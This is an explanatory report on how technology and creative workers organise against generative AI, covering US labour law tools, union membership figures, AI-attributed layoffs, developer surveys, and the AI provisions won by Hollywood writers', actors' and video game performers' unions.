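# Collective action by technology and creative workers against generative AI

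## Who is organising against generative AI, and what means do they have?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code after training on large collections of existing work. Since 2022, several groups of workers have organised against the ways companies build it, sell it and introduce it at work. Some are employees, such as software engineers, game developers, and journalists at newspapers and websites. Others are screenwriters and actors, whom studios hire for one production at a time, or freelance artists, authors and translators, who have clients but no employer. They also include staff whom contracting firms supply to larger technology companies, and data workers, who label training examples or screen out harmful material. Few of these workers want to abolish the technology, and their demands vary considerably between groups.

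"Creative worker" is a convenient name for a writer, performer, artist, journalist, translator or designer, employed or freelance. "Tech worker" is more contentious. Organisers use it for anyone whose labour a technology product depends on, from engineers to the contractors who label data. For *The Future of Tech Labor*, Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 organisers from 28 US workplaces. The interviewees included customer support staff, software testers, logistics workers, gig workers, and engineers at companies that do not sell technology. The researchers took this wide definition from organising groups, which chose it to foster solidarity. In *The “Tech Worker” and its limits*, a member of one such group, the Tech Workers Coalition, describes the aim as an identity that programmers and designers share with the cleaners, warehouse workers and drivers whose work supports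 theirs. The wide definition is still partly an aspiration, since most of the people Sum and colleagues interviewed were full-time employees of technology companies.

Statisticians need categories that a survey can measure, and theirs are mostly narrower. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts people by occupation, and its "computer and mathematical" group had about 6.5 million employees in 2025. CompTIA, a company that sells IT training and certification, gives 9.6 million for the same year in its *State of the Tech Workforce* (2026), because it adds the sales, finance and personnel staff of technology firms. It leaves out gig workers, such as people who label images on a platform, for lack of precise data. Neither count includes the data workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines on whom, as Sum and colleagues note, companies such as OpenAI and Google rely.

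### Five objections

People who sign the same petition often object to different things, and a remedy for one complaint can leave another untouched.

Job loss and worse pay are probably the most widespread complaints. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) put layoffs of tech workers at close to 400,000 between the start of 2025 and June 2026. Only some of those cuts were explicitly linked to AI, so the figure is better evidence of why people are afraid than of AI's effect on jobs. Workers are demanding limits and compensation. The Alphabet Workers Union, at Google's parent company, wants voluntary exit packages offered before anyone is forced to leave, and an end to quotas in performance ratings.

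Other workers object to being made to use AI, or to being watched by it. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer of 14 years and a member of that union, told Bansal of pressure to do more work and to "use this thing that doesn't work to do that work". Workers can have the same objections to tools that work well. A very good coding assistant can still set the pace of the job, and accuracy doesn't make monitoring software more welcome. Here too people mostly ask for limits. They want some choice over tools and some control over what the employer records.

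Training AI on people's work or behaviour without their consent is a separate grievance from surveillance, though the two can occur together. Meta's Model Capability Initiative collects employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI models. By June 2026, over 1,600 employees had signed a petition against it, and Meta had agreed to let staff pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time. Employees who object only to the unconsented training might accept it for a fee, but those who dislike surveillance want the tracking switched off.

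Creative workers usually demand consent and payment for the use of their scripts, drawings, voices and faces. OPB's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) reported in April, before ratification, that the screenwriters' new contract was expected to include rules on matters such as licensing for AI training. A licence would pay writers for the use of their scripts, but it would do little for those who mainly fear being replaced, and the licensed scripts could even be used to train the systems that replace them.

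Actors face a similar split, between digital replicas and synthetic performers. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness, so a contract can require that performer's consent. According to the law firm Jackson Lewis (2026), the 2023 actors' and writers' agreements already dealt with replicas, consent and the use of writers' material. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that copies nobody in particular, so no single person can refuse consent and the dispute is again about jobs.

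Opponents of military and surveillance uses of AI demand outright bans, but on particular uses or customers rather than the technology itself. In May 2026, Google DeepMind staff in the UK voted to unionise to try to stop the company providing AI for military purposes. Many people in such campaigns build the technology for a living and want to continue.

The objection that leads most directly to calls for a halt is that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, or that such systems could help someone cause mass harm. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. That prohibition would still allow companies to sell existing image generators.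 Some artists and game developers, for different reasons, want generative AI out of their own field altogether.

### What workers can do, and what an employer can refuse

In the United States the rules come mainly from the National Labor Relations Act. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, enforces it and runs union elections. The Act covers most employees of private companies and leaves out independent contractors, which puts most freelancers outside it. Roughly in order of legal force, the means are these:

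| Means | Who must agree | If the employer refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strike | The workers who stop work | The stoppage continues; the employer may try to run without them |
| Collective agreement | The union and the employer | No contract; after a genuine deadlock the employer may impose its last offer |
| Grievance and arbitration | Both sides, beforehand, in the collective agreement | An outside arbitrator decides, and a court can enforce the decision |
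| Recognition drive | A majority of the workers concerned | The NLRB holds an election; if the union wins, the employer must bargain |
| Minority union | Those who join | Nothing compels the employer to bargain |
| Petition or open letter | Those who sign | The employer may ignore it |
| Pledge | Those who make it | They turn down the work and bear the cost, or break the promise |

The strike comes first because the law protects it and the employer has no veto, although a strike does not oblige the employer to concede anything. It does not even require a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court upheld the protection of workers at a non-union workplace who had walked out because it was too cold, as the NLRB's *The Right to Strike* recounts. Employees who strike for a concession, such as higher pay or limits on AI, keep their status as employees, but the employer can replace them under certain circumstances.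 Those who strike against an unfair labor practice are safer: the employer can neither dismiss them nor permanently replace them. (An unfair labor practice charge is a complaint to the NLRB that an employer or a union has broken labour law.)

The legality of a strike over AI depends heavily on its purpose. The NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations* says a union may not strike over issues unrelated to employment terms. *The Right to Strike* adds that a strike may not aim to make one company stop doing business with another. A strike against keystroke tracking is plainly about working conditions, but a strike to make a cloud provider drop a defence contract looks much harder to defend. Workers with moral objections to a product therefore tend to have weaker legal tools than workers with complaints about their own working conditions.

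A collective agreement is a binding contract between a union and one or more employers that covers all workers in a defined group, including those who never joined the union. Once a union represents the group, both sides must bargain in good faith over pay, hours, safety practices and other mandatory subjects, but neither has to make concessions. If they reach a genuine deadlock, or impasse, the employer may put its last offer into effect, though the union can dispute the impasse by filing a charge. Until there is an agreement or impasse, the employer generally may not change working conditions on its own, according to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*.

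It is debatable how far this duty to bargain covers AI tools. Subcontracting, relocation and other operational changes may fall outside the mandatory subjects, but the employer must still bargain over their effects on workers. A company might therefore be free to buy an AI system without bargaining over the decision, but still have to negotiate over retraining or severance. An explicit AI clause in the contract removes some of that doubt, which is a large part of why unions want one.

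A grievance is the union's formal allegation that the employer has breached the agreement. If meetings between the two sides do not settle it, an outside arbitrator hears the case and decides. Many agreements also forbid strikes while they are in force, and an employer may dismiss people who strike in breach of such a clause, unless the strike is over certain serious unfair labor practices. Workers under these agreements therefore rely largely on arbitration instead of strikes. The arbitrator applies the contract as written, so a vague promise to consult staff about new technology gives the union little to enforce.

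All of this requires recognition, which is an employer's acceptance, voluntary or ordered by law, that a union may bargain for a group of workers. According to the NLRB's *Your Right to Form a Union*, the Board will hold an election once at least 30 per cent of the workers have signed cards or a petition, and the union needs a majority of the votes cast. The employer can also recognise the union without a vote if a majority of workers have signed cards. If it refuses, the workers can petition for an election or may be able to strike for recognition, as the U.S. Department of Labor's *Basic Steps to Forming a Union* (2024) explains. The employer's legal duties at this stage are in dispute after a federal appeals court rejected an NLRB rule meant to deter violations before elections in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB’s Cemex Ruling to Police Elections*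 (2026).

Workers who cannot get a majority, or do not want to wait for one, can form a minority union, whose members join voluntarily and pay dues. It cannot negotiate a collective agreement, but it can run campaigns, advise members and organise petitions. The Alphabet Workers Union began this way in 2021. Employees have some protection when they do these things together. The NLRB's *Concerted Activity* explains that an employer may not dismiss or threaten people for circulating a petition about working conditions or for taking workplace problems to the press, whether or not they have a union. They can lose that protection if they publicly disparage the employer's products without connecting the criticism to a labour dispute. For example, an engineer who tells a reporter that the company's model is dangerous, without making that connection, may not be protected.

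Workers who are protected from punishment may still get no answer to their demands. In April 2026, over 600 people Oracle had laid off signed a letter asking for higher severance and longer healthcare. The company replied that it would accept only individual letters. Bansal reports that they sent those too, and nothing happened.

A pledge is a public promise by individuals or organisations about their own conduct, such as not using generative AI or not building certain systems. An employer may not know about a pledge until a manager assigns work that it rules out. A pledge is also one of the few means on the list that do not require an employer, so it is open to freelancers, who have nobody to strike against in the ordinary sense.

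### One workplace or a whole industry

American unions usually win recognition at one company, for one defined group of workers, known as a bargaining unit. This suits factories better than the technology industry, where people on the same project may work for several firms. When subcontracted Google workers at HCL, an outsourcing company, unionised in 2019, their legal employer was HCL rather than Google. An engineer who moves to a competitor is no longer covered by the agreement, and organisers at the new company have to start again by collecting signed cards and winning a vote.

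In film and television, by contrast, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates nearly sixty industry-wide agreements on behalf of production companies. A screenwriter who moves between signatory companies works under the same terms, so an AI clause that the union wins once applies across much of the industry. In 2026 the alliance completed a round of bargaining with the directors', writers' and actors' unions (AMPTP, 2026). Industry-wide bargaining in the US depends on companies being willing to bargain together and on unions being strong enough to make that worthwhile, since the law does not require it. Some European countries have bargaining for whole sectors, and many also have works councils, employee-elected bodies with legal rights to be informed or consulted about changes and, in some matters, to block them.

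### How many belong to a union

The best current figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), which draws on a household survey. Members are people who say they belong to a union or similar employee association at their job. "Covered" workers also include non-members whose jobs are under a union contract.

| US employees, 2025 | Union members | Covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
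| Computer and mathematical occupations | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Professional and technical services | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Information industry | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| Film and sound recording | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media occupations | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| Whole private sector | 5.9% | 6.8% |

The Bureau publishes no figure for "the technology industry". The closest available rate for technical staff is the 3.7 per cent for computer and mathematical occupations, about 239,000 people. The rate did not change between 2024 and 2025. The information industry is a poor substitute because it combines parts of the technology business with telecommunications and film. Bansal cites a researcher's estimate of just under 6 per cent for private-sector tech, which matches the rate for the entire private sector and is probably too high for programmers.

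These figures have several limitations. The survey excludes the self-employed, and with them most freelance artists and authors. It also covers only a person's main job, so an actor who mostly waits tables is not counted as a union member in film. The 2025 averages omit October because of the federal government shutdown. The occupational rate combines private companies with public employers, where unions are far more common. The largest tech worker union that Bansal names has about 2,100 people, who work for the University of California, a public employer. The second largest, the New York Times Tech Guild, has just over 700 members.

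## Why did technology workers begin to organise, and what did generative AI change?

Technology workers in the United States were organising well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Emily Mazo, who studies tech labour at Columbia University, described the history to Bansal as a series of waves. From roughly 2014 to 2019, workers mostly protested over social issues, such as government contracts, immigration policy, and race and gender discrimination. From 2019 to 2022, they turned to their own working conditions and to unions. The current wave has grown amid layoffs and orders to use AI.

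### From protest to unions

Several of the best-known early protests took place in 2018. That April, over 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. Staff at Palantir, a data analysis company, demanded that their chief executive stop working with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports migrants. Microsoft employees presented a petition against their company's part in immigrant detention. It had 300,000 signatures, according to The Nation's *Move Fast and Build Solidarity*, but Microsoft had fewer than half that many employees, so most of the signatures must have come from outside the company. The #NoTechForICE campaign combined employee protests with student pledges not to work for companies that had ICE contracts,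 according to *Weaving Privacy and Power* (2022).

In November 2018 about 20,000 Google workers walked out after the New York Times reported that the company had given $90 million to a departing executive whom a colleague had accused of sexual misconduct. They demanded, among other things, new procedures for harassment complaints and a board seat for a workers' representative. They also made demands on behalf of contract and temporary staff, who according to Logic made up more than half of Google's workforce. Claire Stapleton, one of the organisers, recalled in MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) that the walkout "cleared a space for everybody to scream in the streets". Harassment and board seats are workplace matters as well as social ones, so the first two waves are rather hard to separate.

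In Mazo's account, companies mostly ignored these protesters or retaliated against them, and the protesters concluded that they and their bosses had different goals. Some started salary transparency projects, or wrote open letters demanding that a company take back colleagues it had fired. Others formed unions. In September 2019 the HCL contractors who worked for Google in Pittsburgh voted to join the United Steelworkers, and became the first recognised majority union of software engineers in the country. Employees of Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, voted to unionise in February 2020, by 46 votes to 37. Their union, the Office and Professional Employees International Union, launched a local branch for tech workers in January 2021. The Alphabet Workers Union appeared the same month, a few weeks after Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, lost her job at Google in a dispute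 over a paper.

Informal groups also remained active, at some risk to their members. In 2021 trans and non-binary employees at Netflix organised a walkout over the company's support for a Dave Chappelle comedy special, and Netflix fired one of the group's leaders. Netflix said it suspected the leader of leaking internal figures to the press, but OnLabor, a labour law blog, presumed the firing was retaliation.

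The amount of activity is hard to measure. Collective Action in Tech, an archive that tech workers maintain, recorded 114 collective actions in 2019 and 119 in 2020. Its review of 2021 found 69 actions and 12 new unions, but covered only the United States, so its total is not comparable with the earlier ones. The archive relies on public reports, and its early version left out gaming and digital media. Two of its keepers, JS Tan and Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya, told MIT Technology Review that the number of actions fell in 2021 because workers had moved to different kinds of action. A union drive can take a year and appear as a single entry, the same as an open letter that takes a few days. In the archive's records, blue-collar and contract workers led 74 per cent of actions before 2019, but full-time white-collar staff overtook them in 2019.

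### Does social protest lead to labour organising?

Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, tested the sequence statistically with an original dataset. Much of the data probably comes from the same archive, since Collective Action in Tech lists an article in ILR Review, which published the study, among the research that used its records. They use "tech worker" more narrowly than most organisers do, to mean professionals such as software engineers, product managers and designers. They distinguish social activism, such as a protest against an immigration contract, from labour activism over "bread-and-butter" issues such as pay.

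Researchers found that labour activism among technology professionals had risen significantly since 2017, following periods of intense social activism. Using regression, a method of estimating how far one thing predicts another, they found that labour activism was more likely at a company six months to a year after its employees had taken part in social activism.

Tan and colleagues suggest how protests over a company's effect on society could lead to labour activism. Professionals want their work to benefit society, so they begin by objecting to something their company does in the world. Protesting together creates solidarity, but it also brings them into conflict with management, and labour activism develops from that conflict. The idea builds on the sociologist Rick Fantasia's argument that workers develop solidarity during a conflict and don't need to have it beforehand.

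Kickstarter fits this account well. In August 2018 its managers decided to take down the page for a satirical comic about punching Nazis, but backed down after staff objected. Seven months later employees announced a union drive. Google fits less neatly because over two years passed between the walkout and the Alphabet Workers Union, although there were smaller labour actions in between. HCL hardly fits, because the contractors' main complaints were about pay and benefits from the start.

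The protests came first, so the later labour activism is unlikely to have caused them, but this does not prove that the protests caused the labour activism. Companies with more political staff or harsher managers may see more of both. Journalists may also watch a company more closely after its first protest, which would make later disputes there more likely to enter a dataset that depends on public reports. Researchers can adjust for the differences between companies that they can measure, but other differences could still affect the result because protests were not assigned at random. The result also concerns companies rather than individuals, so the people who signed a petition against a contract may not be those who later signed union cards. It also depends a good deal on whether researchers class events like the Google walkout as social or labour activism.

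But some people have clearly taken this route. Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google, says in KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) that he kept politics out of the office until 2023, when Israel's campaign in Gaza made him question how customers used the technology he worked on. He joined the Tech Workers Coalition and became one of its core organisers. He now calls labour organising "one of the most impactful things that we can be doing".

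### Layoffs and orders to use AI

By the time generative AI reached most offices, individual tech workers had lost much of their bargaining power. An unhappy engineer in 2018 could usually find another job. Mazo told Bansal that people in the industry feel far less secure than they did a few years earlier. She blames the repeated layoffs since late 2022 and AI companies' promises to automate programming, which have given employers a "permission structure" for cutting staff. A Meta employee in London described the old attitude among colleagues as "high pay, chance of layoff, fair deal, I'll take it". Monitoring and the transfer of staff to AI teams had made that deal look worse. People who organise for these reasons are concerned about their own jobs from the start, so they skip the first step in Tan and colleagues' account.

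Some employers now say openly that AI lets them manage with fewer people. When Jack Dorsey cut 4,000 jobs at the payments company Block in February 2026, he said that a much smaller team using the company's own tools "can do more and do it better". Others have made enthusiasm for AI a condition of employment. The chief executive of the software company IgniteTech replaced nearly 80 per cent of his workforce after staff resisted a company-wide push to adopt AI, according to Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*.

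Usage targets are a further source of resentment. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", the practice of pushing up AI use for its own sake. Employers can track how much each employee uses AI and penalise those who don't use their full quota of tokens, the small units of text that models process and AI companies commonly charge for. Such targets reward AI use whether or not it helps with the work, which encourages staff to game them. Amazon workers did so with an internal leaderboard of AI use, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

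The two pressures can reinforce each other. In a Financial Times analysis of AI layoffs carried by The Irish Times (2026), a strategist whose job was among 21,000 that Oracle cut in 2026 said managers had pressured staff to use AI. The strategist said "they were using us to train something" that would replace them. Oracle did not respond to a request for comment.

### How many layoffs does AI explain?

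Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps people find work after a layoff, publishes the most widely cited count. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) gives its latest figures for the United States:

| Period | Announced cuts citing AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 5% |
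| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

Employers have cited AI for 214,218 announced job cuts since 2023. AI's share has grown partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports that government cuts fell by 92 per cent, which alone accounts for more than half of the overall decline. But cuts citing AI also rose by 160 per cent. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts for all reasons, more than any other industry and 16 per cent more than in the same months of 2025.

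These are announced cuts, and the reasons are the ones employers gave. Some of the cuts may never happen, and others may take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, named AI among its reasons in November and plans to shrink its product supply workforce by 2030. The monthly figures also vary so much that a few large announcements can probably change the overall pattern. According to *GAGI* (2026), a paper on measuring economic welfare, Challenger introduced the AI category only in May 2023. There is therefore no earlier baseline.

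Many economists doubt the reasons companies give for these layoffs. Blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes is usually called "AI washing". Oxford Economics, a research firm, suspected that some companies were presenting the results of past over-hiring as good news, Fortune (2026) reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing", along with "some real displacement", according to Fortune. Carl-Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks many companies want to impress investors. In the analysis that The Irish Times carried, fewer than half of such announcements led to a higher share price the next day, and the companies did almost 10 per cent worse than the Nasdaq index over the following 30 trading days. Executives may still have hoped to impress investors.

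Losing a job "because of AI" can also mean several things. The software company Atlassian said that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI", so those people lost their jobs to pay for AI rather than because it had taken over their work. Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* cites a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 60 per cent had reduced headcount because they expected AI to make them more efficient, but only 2 per cent had made large reductions because of AI they had actually put to use. The difference matters to unions because retraining might help people whose tasks software has taken over, but it does little for people whose jobs were cut to fund data centres.

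Data on the whole labour market show little sign of mass replacement so far. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a summer 2026 review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, found that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Online job postings for software developers had grown faster than those for other occupations over the previous year. These national averages are fairly strong evidence against a general collapse in white-collar work, but they cannot disprove a particular company's explanation.

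Young workers may be an exception. SIEPR discusses a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found falling employment among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, especially software development and customer service, while employment among their older colleagues held steady. The fall seemed to begin in 2022, when AI tools could do much less, and *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that other factors were already affecting these jobs. Rising interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic are plausible causes. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such factors, the decline was not notable until 2024, which makes AI a more likely cause.

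Challenger's layoff count may overstate how many people employers have dismissed because of AI, but it would not show a fall in the hiring of beginners. GAGI cites an estimate that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent between November 2022 and December 2025, mainly because new entrants found fewer jobs.

### What programmers and game developers think

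Game developers have become much more hostile to generative AI. In a 2026 survey by GDC, which runs the annual Game Developers Conference, 52 per cent of respondents thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the game industry, up from 30 per cent a year earlier and 18 per cent the year before that. Only 7 per cent thought the impact was positive, down from 13 per cent. Opposition was strongest among artists (64 per cent), followed by designers and writers (63 per cent) and programmers (59 per cent). Executives and business staff were the most favourable, but only 19 per cent of them saw a positive impact.

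The survey sampled over 2,300 people, just over half of them in the United States. According to Craig's *Over 50% of game developers say generative AI is harming the industry*, the sample included marketers and investors as well as developers, so the 52 per cent does not represent workers alone. Layoffs may have influenced the answers, since half of the respondents reported layoffs at their employer within the past year. The industry also uses the tools, despite the opposition to AI within it. Business Wire reports that among those who use generative AI, 81 per cent use it for research or brainstorming and 47 per cent for help with code.

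The survey also found that far more workers supported unions than belonged to one. Of the US respondents, 82 per cent supported unionisation in the industry. PocketGamer.biz's *Self-funding rises among game workers as layoffs persist and union interest grows* reports that 62 per cent of respondents wanted to join a union, while 10 per cent belonged to an industry-wide union and 2 per cent to one at their company.

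Programmers in general are friendlier to AI, though increasingly wary. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed over 49,000 developers in 2025. Its summary, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), reports that use was rising while trust fell. Eighty-four per cent used AI tools in their development work or planned to, and 51 per cent of professional developers used them every day. Sixty per cent felt positive about the tools, down from over 70 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and more developers distrusted the accuracy of the output (46 per cent) than trusted it (33 per cent). In a smaller survey that Stack Overflow (2026) published in March, even daily users named lack of trust in the results as an obstacle to learning with AI more often than any other, at 38 per cent.

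Stack Overflow recruits survey respondents mainly through its own channels (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). The survey therefore probably under-represents programmers who have abandoned the site for chatbots, who may be the keenest AI users. The 2026 survey asks about AI tools or agents "in your role at work", whereas earlier editions asked about the development process, so Our World in Data's series on AI use is based on different questions before and after the change.

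A programmer could easily think generative AI is bad for the games industry, as 59 per cent of game programmers do in one survey, and also feel positive about AI tools, as 60 per cent of developers do in the other. A coding assistant may save someone an hour a day and still, in that person's view, lead to fewer jobs and worse games. Organisers will misjudge many of their colleagues if they assume that daily users have no complaints or that critics never use the tools.

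Workers who object to AI are often called Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. The comparison fits better than people who use it as an insult tend to realise. The Luddites were skilled workers, many of whom used machines themselves, and they objected to employers who used frames to make shoddy goods and undercut customary wages. In Nottinghamshire they often broke those employers' frames and left others alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot", and the aim, at least, resembles that of people who want to negotiate over AI rather than abolish it. The means are very different. The law barred the Luddites from forming unions, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, whereas American employees today can organise and strike with some legal protection. Google and Meta also depend on their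 engineers to build AI, while the Luddites' opponents did not depend on them to build the machines. A Yorkshire cropper, who trimmed woollen cloth by hand, could see a shearing frame doing his job, but a programmer who loses her job often has only the employer's word that AI was the reason.

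## What have screenwriters and actors won by striking and bargaining?

Hollywood's screenwriters and actors negotiated some of the earliest and most detailed contract terms on generative AI. Both groups went on strike in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, and both renewed their contracts in 2026 without striking. They objected to particular uses of AI, such as copying an actor's face without permission, and on most points they settled for requirements for consent, payment or disclosure.

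The Writers Guild of America (WGA), two allied unions in Los Angeles and New York, struck first, on 2 May 2023, and stayed out for 148 days. Most of its demands concerned pay and staffing, such as a minimum number of writers per television series and higher payments for popular streaming shows. The guild estimated that its proposals would bring writers $429 million a year, against $86 million under the studios' offer. AI took up a single row in the list of proposals and replies that the WGA (2023) drew up just before the strike. The guild wanted to bar AI from writing or rewriting scripts, keep AI output from counting as source material, and stop companies from training AI on scripts written under the contract. The studios' bargaining alliance, the AMPTP, rejected all of this and offered annual meetings about advances in technology.

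Two days into the strike, the AMPTP (2023) said that AI raised "hard, important creative and legal questions" and needed a lot more discussion. It said writers wanted to use the technology without changing how credits worked, which was complicated because nobody could copyright AI material. The alliance also pointed out that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person, so software could not receive a writing credit. But a studio could still have had a chatbot produce a poor first draft and then hired a person to fix it at the contract's lower fee for rewriting.

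In August, 113 days into the strike, the studios conceded a little, offering a combined 13 per cent pay rise over three years and promising that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote any part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). The guild rejected the offer. About a month later the two sides agreed on a 94-page document. The Los Angeles Times' *What’s really inside the Hollywood writers’ deal?* (2023) counted its terms on AI and minimum staffing among the writers' hard-fought victories.

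### The writers' AI rules

The 2023 rules are still in force, according to the WGA's member guide *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2026. Under those rules, AI is not a writer, and nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for the scripts and other texts that companies pay writers for.

An AI text that a company hands to a writer does not count as source material either. Source material is an earlier work, such as a novel, on which a script draws. A writer who works from it can receive a lower fee and a lesser credit, and can lose "separated rights", a group of rights in an original story that includes payments for sequels. The rule covers only AI text that has not already been published or otherwise exploited, so a studio that bought the film rights to an AI-generated novel already on sale could probably still treat the novel as source material.

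A company cannot require a writer to use AI software. Writers may use it if the company agrees, but they must follow the company's policies. Programmers whose employers set AI usage targets rarely have a comparable right to refuse.

Companies that give writers material must also tell them if AI generated any of it. Without this duty, the rules on pay would be hard to enforce, because writers cannot reliably tell whether AI wrote a draft. The duty still works only if the company knows where the draft came from and admits it.

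The two sides never agreed about AI training. The guild had asked for a ban but settled for a clause that reserves its right to argue that training AI on writers' material already breaches the contract or the law. The clause brings writers no money, but makes it harder for a studio to claim that the guild gave up that argument by signing. The guild has since taken its argument to court alongside other unions and rights holders, and in October 2026 it joined two briefs supporting the New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI.

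### What a first writer earns

The guild had wanted to keep AI from writing scripts at all. Under the final terms a studio may generate as many drafts as it likes, but it saves much less by doing so. Suppose that in late 2026 a studio generates a screenplay for a film costing at least $5 million and hires a writer to turn it into something it can shoot. The WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) sets these minimum fees until 1 May 2027:

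| Work on a high-budget film | Minimum fee |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrite of a screenplay | $46,152 |
| "Page-one" rewrite, if the writer's contract uses that term | $57,500 |
| Original screenplay without a treatment, two drafts | $126,899 |
| First draft of that original screenplay | $92,305 |

If a person had written the draft, the studio could have paid a new writer $46,152 to rewrite it. Because AI produced the draft, the new writer counts as the screenplay's first writer, and the minimum rises to $126,899, or 2.75 times as much. This is partly because the higher fee covers two drafts. But the minimum for the first draft alone is $92,305, about twice the rewrite fee, for what may be similar work. A studio that hires someone for a first draft at up to 225 per cent of the minimum must also employ that person for a paid rewrite.

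The schedule has no separate category for AI drafts, so the example assumes that the story was not taken from another source. If the studio had given the software a novel to adapt, the script would presumably count as non-original, with a minimum of $103,822. The page-one fee, new in 2026, is for replacing all or substantially all of an existing script. A studio that tried to pay it for work on an AI draft would still be $69,399 short of the minimum for an original screenplay.

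This rule matters most to writers who earn close to the minimum, and less to those who can command several times as much. It doesn't help writers who are never hired because a smaller staff did the job with help from AI. The minimum staffing rules for television that the guild won in the same contract probably protect against that better.

### Consent and pay for digital replicas

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in July 2023, while the writers were still on strike. It wanted to stop studios from training AI on actors' work without permission, and to make them obtain consent and pay whenever they used AI to replicate a performer. The studios responded with what they called a groundbreaking proposal to protect performers' digital likenesses, but the union rejected it, according to LAist's *WGA Says Studios Are Trying to Get Striking Writers to Cave*. The actors' strike lasted 118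 days and ended in November.

SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) describes the new contract's separate rules for replicas that a studio makes while employing a performer and those it gets elsewhere. To scan an actress on a day when she has no other work on the film, for example, a producer must give her 48 hours' notice, obtain her consent in a separately signed or initialled statement, and normally pay her for a day. To use the replica later in a scene she never performed, the producer must give her a reasonably specific description of the use and obtain her consent again. The producer then estimates how many days she would have needed to perform the scene in person and pays her for them, possibly with residuals, the further payments performers receive when a film is reused.

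The producer owes nothing extra, however, if the actress's existing fee would have covered the work, or if she is one of the better-paid performers on a flat deal. The producer also needs no consent if the scene stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded. To use the replica in a different film, the producer generally has to get new consent at the time and pay at least the minimum for a day's performance. A producer who uses a replica that someone else created must also get consent, except where the US Constitution protects the use as free speech, as with satire. Consent continues after death unless the performer has explicitly limited it.

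Background actors, or extras, got similar rules. They had particular reason to worry, because a studio can reuse a scan of an anonymous face in a crowd more easily than a scan of a star. But each performer decides alone whether to consent. An extra who needs the day's pay may find it hard to refuse, while a well-known actor can negotiate better terms than the contract requires.

Protection against synthetic performers was much weaker. A producer who wanted to use one in place of a human actor had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment, "if any". The producer needed a real performer's consent if someone typed that performer's name and a facial feature, such as the nose, into an AI system to make a character with a recognisable copy of that feature. The studios agreed only to meet regularly to discuss payment for AI training, again "if any".

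### The video game performers' strike

Performers who supply voices and movements for video games work under another SAG-AFTRA contract, with a group of large game companies. They struck in July 2024, when AI was almost the only issue left. The companies said the two sides had agreed on 24 of 25 proposals. The union objected particularly to the treatment of movement performers, whose recorded movements animate characters that often look nothing like them. A contract that protected only recognisable performers would leave out a stunt performer who plays a monster, even though the company can reuse recorded movements just as it can reuse a voice.

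The union suspended the strike in June 2025 after reaching a tentative deal, and members ratified it in July with about 95 per cent in favour. The contract requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas, and it allows performers to suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike. Pay rose by just over 15 per cent at once. Even so, Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* considers the handling of AI the contract's most notable change. The right to suspend consent closes an obvious gap. Without it, a company could use its actors' replicas to keep producing dialogue while the actors were on the picket line. (Unions of game developers, who write the code and design the games, bargain separately.)

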